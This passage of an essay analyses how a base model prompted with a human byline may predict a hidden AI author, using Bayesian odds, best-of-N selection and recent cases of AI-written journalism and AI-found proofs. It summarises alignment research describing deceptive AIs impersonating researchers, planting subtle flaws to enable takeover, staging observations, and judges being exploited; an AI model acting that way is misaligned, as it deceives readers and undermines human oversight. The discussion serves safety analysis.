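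The choice is starting to matter in practice because developers have begun to train large models on text with labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an openly released model, describes putting readable metadata before each training text, including its content type, language, domain and source.

### "According to Wikipedia"

A user can also name an institution in a request. Weller and colleagues compared several such instructions on ChatGPT in *According to* (2023). The best was "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia".

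They measured the effect with a score called QUIP. As *Verifiable by Design* (2024) explains, it is the share of short character sequences in an answer, usually 25 characters long, that also appear word for word in a trusted collection of text:

> QUIP(x) = (sequences in x that appear in the collection) / (all sequences in x)

The instructions that named a source scored at least as high as the plain question, and instructions to avoid such grounding scored the same or lower. Accuracy also rose in some cases, by up to 6% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, and by 2.5% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts.

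QUIP measures copying, so an answer can score well by quoting accurately without answering the question. The instruction also gives the model a different role than an institutional prompt does. When a user asks ChatGPT to draw on Wikipedia, readers take the answer as an AI's use of a source, not as the work of Wikipedia's editors. With a base model, a document that begins "According to Wikipedia" is probably a blog post or a school essay, since an encyclopedia seldom cites itself. Someone who wants the model to predict an encyclopedia article should give it the start of one.

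### Why better answers don't point to a human author

None of these gains shows that an institution's name makes a model predict a human author. A multiple-choice test measures which answer the model gives the highest probability. A human quiz writer and an AI are about equally likely to write "A whale is a mammal", so a correct answer under factmonster.com is little evidence of which one the model is predicting. An address could even improve the answers while making an AI author more likely. For example, a current model might well treat factquizmaster.com as a site that generates its pages automatically.

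Lower toxicity is even weaker evidence that the model is predicting a human author, because people write most of the insults on the internet and assistants rarely write any. A prompt that moves the prediction away from angry forum posts may also make many human authors less likely. Copied text isn't good evidence either, because an AI can quote an encyclopedia word for word.

A direct test would compare two sites whose articles are equally good but written by different kinds of authors. One could be an archive that closed before language models existed, and the other a site that openly publishes AI text. Researchers could have a base model trained with addresses write under each site's address, then measure the probability it assigns to the author being human. The two probabilities should differ if the model has learned who writes for each site, and should be about the same if it has learned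 only how accurate each site is. None of the experiments with addresses included this comparison.

An institution's writers can also change while its name stays the same. If AIs have drafted some of the articles in Corbett's magazine since 2022, the same masthead appears on issues from before and after that change, so the prompt should also include an issue date.

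## When text is too good for its byline

Hubinger and colleagues use chess to explain the main risk of prompting for exceptional work. A superb game in 1990 was almost certainly played by two superb humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game had almost certainly been played by a machine. A predictor has to weigh everyone who could have produced a document, and as AI systems improve, they make up a growing share of those who could have produced an exceptional one, even when it has a human name at the top.

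They give two reasons to expect the problem to grow. As AIs publish more, any article is more likely to be AI-written, whatever its quality. And as AIs get better, high quality becomes stronger evidence of an AI author.

In parts of mathematics, as in chess, exceptional work has started to suggest that an AI produced it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes how a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, proved a conjecture, open since 2008, about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run. In 2010, such a proof would have pointed to a brilliant mathematician. For a model trained on text from 2026, the next proof of this kind is good evidence of an AI's work, even if a mathematician has signed it.

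Unlike prose, chess has a single scale of strength, and machines are clearly ahead on it. In the fiction that experts judged for *Art or Artifice?* in 2023, the signs of machine writing were mostly faults, such as a summary sentence at the end of each paragraph and lofty but superficial figurative language. High quality therefore makes an AI author more likely only when AIs do that kind of work better than the person named in the byline.

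### The odds of a hidden AI author

Suppose a prompt has Ines Corbett's byline and also contains convincing evidence that her article is extraordinary, for example that it settles a question arborists have argued about for decades. The probability of a *hidden AI author*, an AI behind the human byline, depends on three numbers:

- π is the share of articles with such a byline that an AI wrote.
- q_A is the chance that an AI-written article of this kind reaches the required quality.
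- q_H is the chance that an article by Corbett reaches it.

To keep the calculation short, assume that the author is either Corbett (H) or an AI (A), with no human imitators. If g is the evidence of quality, Bayes' rule gives:

> p(A | g) / p(H | g)
>
> = [ p(A) / p(H) ] × [ p(g | A) / p(g | H) ]
>
> = [ π / (1 − π) ] × [ q_A / q_H ]

The first factor is the prior odds that an AI wrote the text, and the second is the likelihood ratio for the text's quality.

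Suppose, for illustration, that π is 2%, q_A is 5% and q_H is 0.01%, so Corbett would write something this good once in 10,000 articles. Out of a million articles with Corbett's byline, AIs wrote 20,000 and Corbett wrote 980,000. About 1,000 of the AI articles reach the standard, compared with 98 of Corbett's. The probability that an AI wrote an article that reaches the standard is therefore 1,000/1,098, or about 91%.

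| π | q_A | q_H | Probability of an AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 0.01% | 91% |
| 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 51% |
| 2% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.01% | 5% |

If Corbett reaches the standard as often as the AI does, the quality is no evidence either way and the probability that the AI wrote the text stays at 2%. For example, a prompt might ask only for one of her outstanding columns, and one in 20 columns might be outstanding for both her and the AI. The danger comes from asking for work far better than her best columns. With π at 2%, the AI becomes the more likely author once it reaches the standard more than 49 times as often as she does.

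A very low π makes it much more likely that Corbett wrote the article. If AIs wrote only one in 10,000 of the articles with such a byline, the probability that Corbett wrote the same extraordinary article would still be about 95%.

Nobody knows q_H to within a factor of ten for work that a person has never done, and an error of that size moves the result from 91% to 51%. The result also depends on the model's own estimates, which may differ from the user's. Hubinger and colleagues raise this problem for prompts that describe unusual world events. A user may think an event fairly likely while the model, with a better understanding of international politics, assigns a higher probability to manipulation by an AI than to the event.

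### Keeping only the best samples

A user can raise the probability of an AI author without mentioning quality in the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains only Corbett's byline and an ordinary title, and the user generates many articles and discards any that aren't extraordinary. With the numbers above, about one sample in 900 passes, and nine in ten of the passing samples come from the part of the prediction in which an AI is the author.

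Keeping only these samples has the same effect as putting evidence of quality into the prompt. Exact sampling still leaves each author's average share unchanged, as shown earlier, so the AI's share across all the samples is still 2%. But in the small part that the user reads, its share is 91%.

Most people who select outputs don't use a fixed standard. They generate a certain number, N, and keep the best, a method called *best-of-N sampling*. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, this leaves the model itself unchanged. It does change which texts come out, and *BOND* (2024) derives by how much. If ties are rare, the result simplifies to:

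> p_N(x) ≈ N × p(x) × F(x)^(N−1)

Here F(x) is the share of the model's outputs that score no higher than x. When N is 100, a text that scores higher than 99% of the others becomes about 37 times as likely, and a middling text is almost never selected.

The next table applies best-of-N to the Corbett example. It assumes the judge can tell only whether an article meets the extraordinary standard, and picks at random among articles that tie.

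| Samples generated | Chance that at least one reaches the standard | Chance that the chosen article is by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 3% |
| 100 | 10% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 61% |
| 5,000 | 99.6% | 91% |

Picking the best of a few drafts is therefore fairly safe. Choosing one of N samples can also never make any text more than N times as likely as before, so an author who starts with a share of 0.01% can reach at most 0.1% after a choice among ten. This limit offers no protection when N is in the thousands, as it may be in automated searches.

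A statistical review, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), warns that a larger N makes it easier to find outputs that exploit errors in the judge's scoring. If some of the model's possible authors try to please the judge and others try to be right, a large search will favour those trying to please wherever the judge can't tell the difference.

Training can apply the same selection permanently. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a theoretical result by Korbak and others about reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward. If the training also penalizes the model for moving away from its original predictions, the ideal outcome is a Bayesian update of those predictions:

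> p_new(x) ∝ p(x) × exp( r(x) / β )

Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty makes the update small, and with no penalty the reward counts as infinitely strong evidence. If r is the logarithm of the probability that a text meets some standard, and β is 1, training has the same effect as adding that standard to every prompt. The researchers are unsure how closely real training follows this ideal. To the extent that it does, rewarding a model for better and better Corbett columns would also train it to predict whoever is most likely to write them.

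Selecting for quality yields text that has passed some test, but a prompt for quality can describe a masterpiece that the model is unable to write. Such a prompt still raises the probability of an AI author, without improving the output. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing increasingly unlikely prompts, measuring how much the output improves at each step, and stopping when it no longer does.

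### Three ways an AI could be behind the name

The formula treats all hidden AI authors alike, but an AI could be writing under Corbett's byline for quite different reasons, and the article would continue differently in each case.

*AI ghostwriting* means Corbett had an AI write the article and signed it. A model that predicts this case would treat most of the article's context as true. The magazine published it, Corbett lists it on her website, and she will defend it if someone objects. The text would probably sound like an AI assistant, but its aims would mostly be Corbett's, since she asked for it and could reject it. Her confirmation that the article is hers would not rule out ghostwriting, because she would say the same thing if an AI had written it.

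The best evidence about ghostwriting comes from Desai and colleagues, who had models judge the source of a document's ideas separately from the source of its prose. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of the ideas in 99% of documents where an AI had written up a person's ideas, and in 98% of those where a person had written up an AI's. On the second kind, a detector trained specifically to judge ideas scored 68% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 30%. Documents of this second kind matter most for a text that is too good for its byline. If Corbett explains an AI's diagnosis in her own words, she wrote the prose but couldn't have produced the diagnosis herself.

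Human ideas also remain recognizable in AI prose. When Desai and colleagues had Argon rewrite stories to disguise the author's style, Opus 5.5 still identified an average of 27.5 of the 34 authors most familiar to it, down from 32. So if a model recognizes Corbett in an article that sounds like an assistant, she may have supplied the content. This check wouldn't work for a little-known arborist, whose writing the model couldn't recognize.

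*Impersonation* means that an AI writes text that is meant to pass as Corbett's, although she had no part in it. The predicted author then has a reason to stay in character, so the continuation should keep to her style and published opinions, perhaps more consistently than she does, and avoid easily checked facts about her. A careful impersonator would also avoid writing much better than she does, so extraordinary quality is weaker evidence for impersonation than the AI's ability alone would suggest. The exception is an AI that needs the quality to win the reader's trust. Adam Jermyn's 2022 post *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* describes an AI that pretends to be a human doing very good alignment research, but the work has a subtle flaw that lets the AI take over once people use it.

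If Corbett denied writing the article, or if it appeared on none of the pages she controls, that would be strong evidence of impersonation. A good match with her style would not be evidence against impersonation. Little-known writers are harder to impersonate. When Opus 5.5 imitated Reddit users, it attributed no imitation to the right person for the 149 accounts that it didn't know and couldn't identify from real comments.

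With a *fabricated byline*, the named author doesn't exist, or somebody has put a real person's name on the text without trying to write as that person. A model that treats the byline as fabricated would continue the text as if it came from something like a website that fills its pages automatically. The continuation would have no particular voice, the biography at the end might not fit the article, and the same name might appear on articles about mortgages and dog food. The most useful evidence is whether the named author left traces elsewhere, such as a reply from another arborist in a 2012 issue.

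This explanation poses a problem for anyone who invents an expert for a prompt, because a made-up expert has no such traces. The expert's name could matter too. When Desai and colleagues asked models what gives away text by Google's Gemini, the answers included its tendency to give invented people common default names. Letting an AI choose the expert's name may therefore add evidence that an AI wrote the text.

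We can use more invented numbers to see how evidence affects the three explanations differently. We split the 2% from the example into 1.5% for ghostwriting, 0.4% for fabricated bylines and 0.1% for impersonation, and assume that all three kinds of AI reach the extraordinary standard 5% of the time. Suppose the text also closely matches Corbett's style, and that her own articles do so 90% of the time, an impersonator's 50%, a ghostwriter's 5%, and an article with a fabricated byline 0.1%.

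| Author | Before any evidence | After extraordinary quality | After a close match in style as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corbett | 98% | 9% | 58% |
| AI ghostwriter | 1.5% | 68% | 25% |
| AI with a fabricated byline | 0.4% | 18% | 0.1% |
| AI impersonator | 0.1% | 5% | 17% |

The match in style makes Corbett the most likely author again, as the prompter wanted. But if the author is an AI, the match also raises the chance that it is impersonating Corbett from 5% to 40%, because style evidence mostly rules out AIs that weren't trying to deceive anyone.

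### A post from 2050

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who posts online as johnswentworth, made a related argument in 2022 about prompts set in the future. He started from the idea of having a model simulate alignment researchers until they solve the problem, which he considered the best of the simple proposals because simulated researchers should do no worse than the real ones and could work faster. Ideally, one would run exact copies of their minds for a long time in a stable environment that is good for research. In practice, people mean training a model on existing text and prompting it for a "johnswentworth post from the year 2050", which is very different.

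Such a prompt is useful only if the model can predict ideas that Wentworth hasn't had yet. A model that stays too close to its training data will only repeat his old posts. But a model that predicts the future well may predict that an AI will have taken over the world before 2050. The most likely author of a johnswentworth post from that year is then a far more capable AI pretending to be him, and it would presumably write posts meant to influence readers in ways that help bring about the takeover. The prompt works only for models that generalize far enough to predict new ideas but not far enough to predict a takeover. Wentworth thought nobody knew how wide that range is, or whether it is wide enough to be useful.

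He measured the limit in *bits*, where each bit of improvement doubles the chance of an outcome. If a model gives humanity a 1-in-32 chance of surviving advanced AI, success needs five bits, because 2⁵ is 32. A prompt can't easily provide them. Suppose an AI takes over in the other 31 of 32 futures and publishes under Wentworth's name as often as he would have. By the odds formula, an ideal predictor would then put the probability that an AI wrote the post at 31/32, or about 97%, even if the prompt demanded no special quality. Hubinger and colleagues similarly found that predicting the future is safe mainly when misaligned AIs were already unlikely to exist in it.

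Wentworth argued that specifying a future without a takeover would not get around this, because a prompt can only select from text the model already treats as possible, and simulating a different world would require changing the model's internals. Even that might not be enough. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is one in a million, most of the futures that avoid it may be ones in which a nuclear war or an asteroid stopped AI development, rather than ones in which researchers worked in peace.

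A reader objected that a good enough prompt should get the model to adopt the right context, as it does when the prompt says that a text is a forum post and not fiction. Wentworth agreed that this could work for dates, because the training data covers many years and a model could learn how posts change over time and continue the trend to 2050. But all the data comes from our world, and none from a world known to be safe from takeover, so the model has no examples from which to learn the difference.

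This is a good argument against distant dates, but it depends on the model assigning a high probability to a takeover. It also doesn't establish how many bits are available in practice, so it gives no reason to reject modest requests. Wentworth himself said that if human-level AI arrived next month and couldn't be delayed, people should prompt for future alignment research, starting with the near future and reading the results before prompting for later dates.

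### Near dates, short sessions and unlikely weather

The obvious response is to ask for text from the near future, as Wentworth recommended. Jermyn proposed predicting about five years of posts on an alignment research forum, or fewer if five years seemed too risky. Users could also steer the predicted researchers towards the most important problems, or ask them what they wished they had done instead. These mild requests shouldn't make the model much more likely to predict an AI author. Users could also run many predictions in parallel.

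Hubinger and colleagues point out that a near date can backfire if the request is hard. Researchers are very unlikely to solve the whole alignment problem by next year, so a prompt that says they did needs another explanation. In the odds formula, an earlier date lowers π but can lower q_H by a larger factor. In the Corbett example, if an earlier date halved π to 1% but made her ten times less likely to reach the standard, the probability of an AI author would rise from 91% to 98%.

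Another reply to Wentworth was to repeat a short session. The simulated researcher would wake up on the same date each time, with no memory of earlier sessions but with a written record of the work so far. This would give the researcher plenty of time while keeping the outside world close to the present, when an AI takeover is less likely. Occasional checks with the real researcher could show whether the model's predictions were still accurate. There would still be some risk of an AI takeover during the session.

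Giving the written record back to an ordinary predictor causes a problem. Jermyn considered a similar scheme in which a user takes five years of predicted research, prompts the model as if that research existed today, and asks for five more years. He rejected it because research that appears out of nowhere almost guarantees that a powerful AI is involved. Hubinger and colleagues add that the record becomes less probable with each round, since a year of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year. The repeated session therefore needs a way to make the model treat the record as the researcher's own notes, which an ordinary prompt doesn't provide. Jermyn saw no such problem with reading an answer and using it to think of a better question.

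Running many short sessions in parallel avoids an implausible record, but the risk accumulates across sessions. If each session independently has a 1% chance of an AI author, a user who runs a hundred should expect to get one. The total risk grows more slowly if the sessions share the same uncertainty. If the model's predictions already reflect certainty about whether dangerous AIs are common, and only the user is unsure, running more sessions adds no risk.

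A third reply is that an unlikely text isn't necessarily evidence of a hidden AI. One reader of Wentworth's argument suggested prompting with a particular sequence of rainy and sunny days. Every exact sequence over a month is extremely improbable, so the improbability of this one doesn't call for an exotic explanation. Only the ratio q_A/q_H matters in the odds formula. If the sequence is equally improbable with and without a hidden AI, the ratio is one and the odds don't change. The same is true of many details in a Corbett prompt, such as the names of the five streets where she examined the trees.

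The reader also gave a more ambitious example, in which a weather pattern changes turnout in key districts and politicians who regulate AI strictly win as a result. This could make a dangerous AI less likely without anyone doing brilliant work. The reader admitted that the model might instead infer that an AI had engineered the weather. The conditions would help only if they reduced the probability of a dangerous AI faster than they made the whole story improbable.

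I think the discussion shows that this distinction between improbable details and difficult work is right only up to a point, which Hubinger and colleagues identify.

An AI that knew which observations users would ask for could arrange or fake them, so q_A would be close to one. Any observation less likely than the existence of such an AI would then probably come from the AI. A weather pattern is safe to ask for only while no AI has a reason to produce it.

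Readers of Jermyn's earlier post, *Conditioning Generative Models*, disagreed about how often this matters. One argued that when a future is very unlikely given a safe present, more of its probability comes from hidden pasts in which an AI had already taken over. Jermyn asked why an AI staging strange events should be more likely than humans happening to do something strange. The formula can't settle this, because the answer depends on what the AI would want people to see.

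### Whether the hidden author would do harm

A hidden AI author matters for safety because readers who see a human name expect human mistakes and motives. If the model is predicting an AI that is trying to mislead its readers, checking the text's quality may not reveal this, since the high quality is what made an AI the likely author.

A weak model can't write above its own level, even if it is predicting a superintelligence. This limits how clever the deception can be, but it doesn't make the text trustworthy. A model only as capable as Corbett could still recommend a treatment that slowly kills the trees, and her readers might not notice for years. Hubinger and colleagues argue that to imitate a hostile AI, a model only has to understand that such AIs could exist and what they might try, which people already understand. They also think that hundreds of human-level systems doing their best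 to act like a malign superintelligence could together be a serious danger.

The other objection is that an AI author may be harmless. Most AIs that write articles today are probably ordinary assistants doing what someone asked. If only 1% of the possible AI authors were hostile, a 91% probability of an AI author would mean a 0.9% probability of a hostile one. That is much less alarming than 91%, but it is about 45 times the 0.02% probability under the same assumption without the demand for quality. The 1% may also be too low for the hardest requests, if the AIs able to meet them are less well controlled than ordinary assistants.

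Adding more evidence of ability to a prompt doesn't rule out a deceptive AI as the author. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn imagines a prompt for "Alice", the world's best alignment researcher, who does well on a set of test problems. She could be a helpful expert, a deceptive AI, or an overconfident human who got lucky. Adding correct proofs of 132 theorems to the prompt makes the lucky human unlikely, but a deceptive AI could have proved them too. Jermyn proposes describing a world in which a hostile AI would gain by revealing itself, then checking whether Alice does so. He concedes that this test would miss an AI that had committed to causing only subtle harm.

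Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject several arguments that an advanced algorithm trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction. Their conclusion is reassuring about a model that learns only from people, but a base model trained on the recent web also learns from text written by AIs, some of it published under human names.

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a 2022 post written under Hubinger's mentorship, rated the risk of a manipulative simulation as very low at the time. It recommended accepting some of that risk to reduce likelier dangers, such as running out of time to solve alignment. That was reasonable when AIs wrote little and wrote badly. Both π and q_A have risen since, so the same prompt is now riskier.

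## How often human bylines cover AI-written work

A base model learns how reliably a human byline indicates a human author, both from the signed texts in its training data and from what people later write about those texts, including confessions, editors' notes, accusations and denials. The odds formula for a hidden AI author assumed that AI wrote 2% of articles with bylines like Ines Corbett's, but that figure was invented. Researchers have measured the real share for several kinds of published text, with results from about one in a thousand to almost half.

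### An audit of American newspapers

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in summer 2025. Pangram flagged about 9% of them. It labelled just over half of these as AI-generated and the rest as mixed, meaning some passages looked human and others didn't. The researchers also checked 44,803 opinion pieces from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, going back to August 2022.

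| Text | Period | Flagged as AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion pieces in the three national papers | 2022 | 0.1% |
| Opinion pieces in the three national papers | 2025, to September | 3.4% |
| Opinion pieces in the three national papers | Summer 2025 | 4.6% |
| News in the same three papers | Summer 2025 | 0.7% |
| All papers with a circulation above 100,000 | Summer 2025 | 1.7% |
| Smaller papers | Summer 2025 | 9.3% |

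The people whose opinion pieces were flagged included Nobel laureates, senators, governors and chief executives, and most were occasional guest writers. The flagging rate among veteran columnists was below 0.5%, so a famous guest's byline is weaker evidence of human writing than a staff columnist's, even in the same newspaper. Most of the flagged pieces were labeled "mixed", and that label doesn't show whether an AI drafted the flagged passages or only edited them.

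Some of the paper's authors work for the company that makes Pangram, so the error checks matter. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when ChatGPT was new or didn't exist, a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The table's 2022 figure is therefore consistent with no AI use.

Missed AI texts are a bigger problem. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran two detectors on 105 articles from websites that earlier reporting had linked to low-quality AI content. If an AI really wrote all of them, Pangram missed 31% and its competitor GPTZero 30%. A standard correction uses both kinds of error:

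> true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For 2025 opinion pieces, this gives (3.4 − 0.1) / (68.6 − 0.1), or about 4.8%. With the 97% detection rate Pangram reached in tests by Desai and colleagues, the result stays at 3.4%. Neither detection rate comes from tests on op-eds, so the range is only a rough guide.

Later counts are less systematic. In an August blog post, *AI writing already appearing on NYT, WSJ, WASHPOST opinion pages*, Mark (2026) reported that Pangram had rated 10 of 310 recent guest pieces in the three papers as at least 80% AI. That is about 3%, but the audit's figures also cover staff writers and pieces with much less AI text, so comparing the two doesn't show a trend. In November 2026, Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 1,000 recent news articles, and Pangram labelled 812 of them as human. They chose the articles for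 that test, so the other 188 don't prove that AI use in newspapers has doubled.

The rate may also be much lower elsewhere. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) trained a classifier to find news that ChatGPT had rewritten or revised, and it flagged 2–3% of sampled articles from three Turkish outlets in January 2026. That share is so small that false positives could account for all of it.

### Ghostwriting that authors admit

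In August 2026, the investor Stanley Druckenmiller published an op-ed in *The Wall Street Journal* criticizing the US Treasury's interventions in the bond market. Readers ran it through Pangram, which rated it 100% AI. According to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller's WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, Druckenmiller told a reporter, "Of course I used AI", and said he now writes everything that way. He denied that an AI had written the whole piece and said he had rejected many of its suggestions.

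The *Journal*'s opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended the op-ed as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. The same month, the *Financial Times* added a note to a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann, according to Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026). The note said that AI had condensed a longer draft, which the paper's code forbids. Most editors seem closer to the *Financial Times*' stricter position. Nieman Lab contacted 24 American newspapers, and none of the editors who replied would accept AI-written op-eds, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*.

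Gigot's defence assumes that the named author of an op-ed vouches for its ideas, if not its wording. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector built to test that kind of claim, which judges a document's ideas from an outline instead of the full text. It gave a 98.3% probability that the ideas in Druckenmiller's op-ed came from an AI, well above its threshold of 86.3%. The researchers say this isn't direct evidence of how he worked, and a detector's estimate can't show what he believed.

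In their other tests, Pangram flagged 54.6% of one set of human essays after a language model had made only minor corrections, but just 8% of 50 stories that people wrote in their own words from an AI's outline. These tests used a newer version of Pangram than the newspaper audit did. If the older version behaved similarly, the audit counted some writers who used AI only for minor corrections and missed most of those who put an AI's ideas into their own words.

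An op-ed's byline is good evidence of whose opinion the text supports, but weaker evidence of who wrote the sentences. If Druckenmiller writes everything with AI, the model learns his style from those published columns. A prompt for a new column by him may then produce an AI's prose even when the model is predicting him as accurately as it can.

Organizations use AI in their texts even more often. Aerts (2026), in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, reports that 48% of the releases on PR Newswire in June 2026 contained AI text, about twice the share of a year earlier. The figure comes from the company that makes Pangram. Press releases seldom had a personal author even before AI, and the issuing company's name mainly shows who approved the text. An institutional prompt meant to produce human writing should therefore use a kind of document that particular people are known to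 write.

### Invented reporters and invented quotations

In August 2025, the trade publication Press Gazette exposed Margaux Blanchard, a freelancer who probably never existed. TheWrap counted six American and British publications that had carried the byline, in *Publications Including Wired, Business Insider Take Down Apparently Fake Articles*. One was the magazine of Index on Censorship, a free-expression non-profit. Its publisher concluded that the Blanchard article "appears to have been written by AI" (Tobitt, 2025, *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*).

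*Wired* published a feature by Blanchard about couples who marry in online spaces such as *Minecraft*. It quoted several people who don't appear to exist, and the magazine later admitted that the piece had not gone through a proper fact-check, as Tobitt reported in *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'*. The editors first became suspicious when Blanchard couldn't supply the details for the payment system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the feature through two AI detectors, and both judged it likely to be human, according to MediaPost's *'Wired' And 'Business Insider' Take Down AI-Generated Articles*.

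Business Insider later deleted at least 34 more articles under 13 other bylines. The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* says only that AI may have helped write them, so they are stronger evidence of false names than of AI authors. Russell and colleagues found a more complete fabrication, a newspaper called *Argonaut*. Pangram labelled all of the newspaper's articles as AI-generated, and the researchers could find no details online about any of its staff.

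What a model learns from such a case depends on the date of the copy in its training data. A copy of *Wired*'s site from before the removal contains an ordinary feature with a human byline, while a later copy has an editor's note in its place. Such notes give a model explicit examples of fake reporters, but the fabrications that editors miss stay in the data as human journalism. A model may therefore learn to recognize the signs that exposed Blanchard, such as quotations from untraceable people, and still treat a more careful fake as human work.

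Impersonation is harder to document, because a successful case looks like the real person's work. Steven Rosenbaum's nonfiction book about AI is a partial example, since it contained invented quotations from real people. *AI writing is A-ok if you're a billionaire* (Dhawan, 2026) reports that the error came from Rosenbaum's use of AI. In the model's training data, each of these quotations pairs a real person's name with words that person never produced, although a few false quotations are much less than a whole book in someone else's name, and possibly nobody intended to deceive.

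Human-written articles can also quote AI-generated text. Russell and colleagues describe a *Calexico Chronicle* article that Pangram rated as human, although it contained an official-sounding quotation that looked AI-generated. The reporter probably received the quotation in that form. A signed article can therefore have several latent authors, and the byline is evidence about only one of them.

### Proofs with human names and a proof signed by Claude

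Some of the most important recent papers in mathematics and computer science say openly that an AI found the result. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two long-standing hypotheses about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems, such as deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The byline has two human names, but the abstract credits Claude with discovering the algorithm.

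According to a section at the end of the paper, an Anthropic employee asked an internal research model to verify and improve some constructions in cryptography. The model instead developed the new algorithm, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two researchers in September 2026 under a confidentiality agreement. They simplified and strengthened it, derived further consequences, used Claude to help write the paper, and took full responsibility for it.

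They also mention in a footnote that they had tried similar approaches before, without success. This is unusually direct evidence about the ratio in the odds formula, because two leading experts had failed with the same kind of idea and the AI succeeded while working on something else. But it is only one case, chosen because it succeeded, so it doesn't show how often such sessions fail.

For a predictor, the human names on this paper identify the people who understood the result, explained it and answer for it. Readers of the abstract also learn that Claude found it. But other papers will cite the work under its two human authors' names, and their reference lists won't mention Claude. A model trained on many citations of the paper and few copies of its abstract could attribute the discovery to the two humans.

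Publishing rules can lead to human bylines on AI-written work without any dishonesty. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) notes that most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which says that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper. Under this rule, a journal has to publish an AI's theorem under someone else's name. OpenAI avoided the question in May 2026 by listing only "OpenAI" as the author of its paper on the Erdős unit distance problem.

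Anthropic put its model's own name on a paper in December. The paper gives a negative answer to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes a five-page text signed "Claude, Anthropic". An internal model found the proof on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and helped improve the writing.

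Earlier human attempts at the same problem had reached the opposite answer. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced in 2013 that the answer was yes, then withdrew their paper after others found a gap. Two preprints from 2023 made the same claim, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) points out that Claude's theorem contradicts both. A model trained on the literature about this problem would therefore have been trained on mistaken solutions with human bylines and a correct one with an AI byline.

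The same audit mentions the mathematician Cătălin Badea's walkthrough of the construction. It contains an outstanding proof under a human byline, but its title presents it as an explanation. A byline prompt that resembles it could lead a model to predict a human explaining an AI's discovery instead of a human making one.

Excellent results can also come with poor prose. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, answering a famous question in geometry. Quanta Magazine reports that the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid thought the accompanying paper, which was nearly 100 pages long and written using Claude, was very poorly written. So clumsy writing in a paper that proves a major theorem may suggest an AI author rather than a struggling human one.

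### What missing disclosure shows

When most people who use AI say so, a text without any such statement is more likely to be human. Let d be the share of AI-written texts that disclose it, and suppose human authors never claim AI help they didn't have. Then:

> odds of an AI author, given no disclosure = earlier odds × (1 − d)

Russell and colleagues read a sample of 200 flagged articles and found that only seven authors disclosed AI use, a disclosure rate (d) of 3.5%. If 9.1% of all articles involve AI, an article with no disclosure still has an 8.8% chance of involving it. In a field where 90% of authors who used AI disclosed it, that chance would fall to 1%.

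Nobody knows how often human bylines cover AI-written work in mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial reason to advertise their models' discoveries, while a researcher who needs a job or a prize may have a reason to keep quiet. Papers that openly credit an AI show that AIs can do this work, but not how many other AI-written papers carry only human names.

### Why date, field and quality change the rate

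An early date makes an AI author unlikely only if nobody has rewritten the text since. One reporter in the newspaper audit apparently republished stories from 2021 as AI-assisted versions in 2025. For new columns, the AI share depends heavily on outlet and topic. In the summer of 2025, detected AI use was 27.7% for weather, 16.1% for science and technology, and 4.3% for conflict and war. It was 8% for articles in English and 31% for those in other languages.

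A user can't multiply these differences together, because small papers may also run more weather reports. The best figure for Corbett would come from an audit of guest columns about trees in papers like hers, but no audit is that specific.

The quality of a text can raise or lower the probability that an AI wrote it. Russell and colleagues checked 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written articles by hand and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the human-written ones. Finding no such claim in an article therefore multiplies the odds of an AI author by 59/95, or about 0.62. Careful work was thus evidence of a human author in newspapers in 2025, but in a proof of a famous open problem in late 2026 it is evidence of an AI author.

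These two kinds of evidence enter the odds formula in different places. The newspaper rates describe ordinary articles, so they can serve as π, the starting share before any evidence of quality. A count of AI authors among only the best proofs would already reflect quality, so multiplying it by the quality ratio would count quality twice and overstate the probability that the author is an AI.

### The rate a model learns

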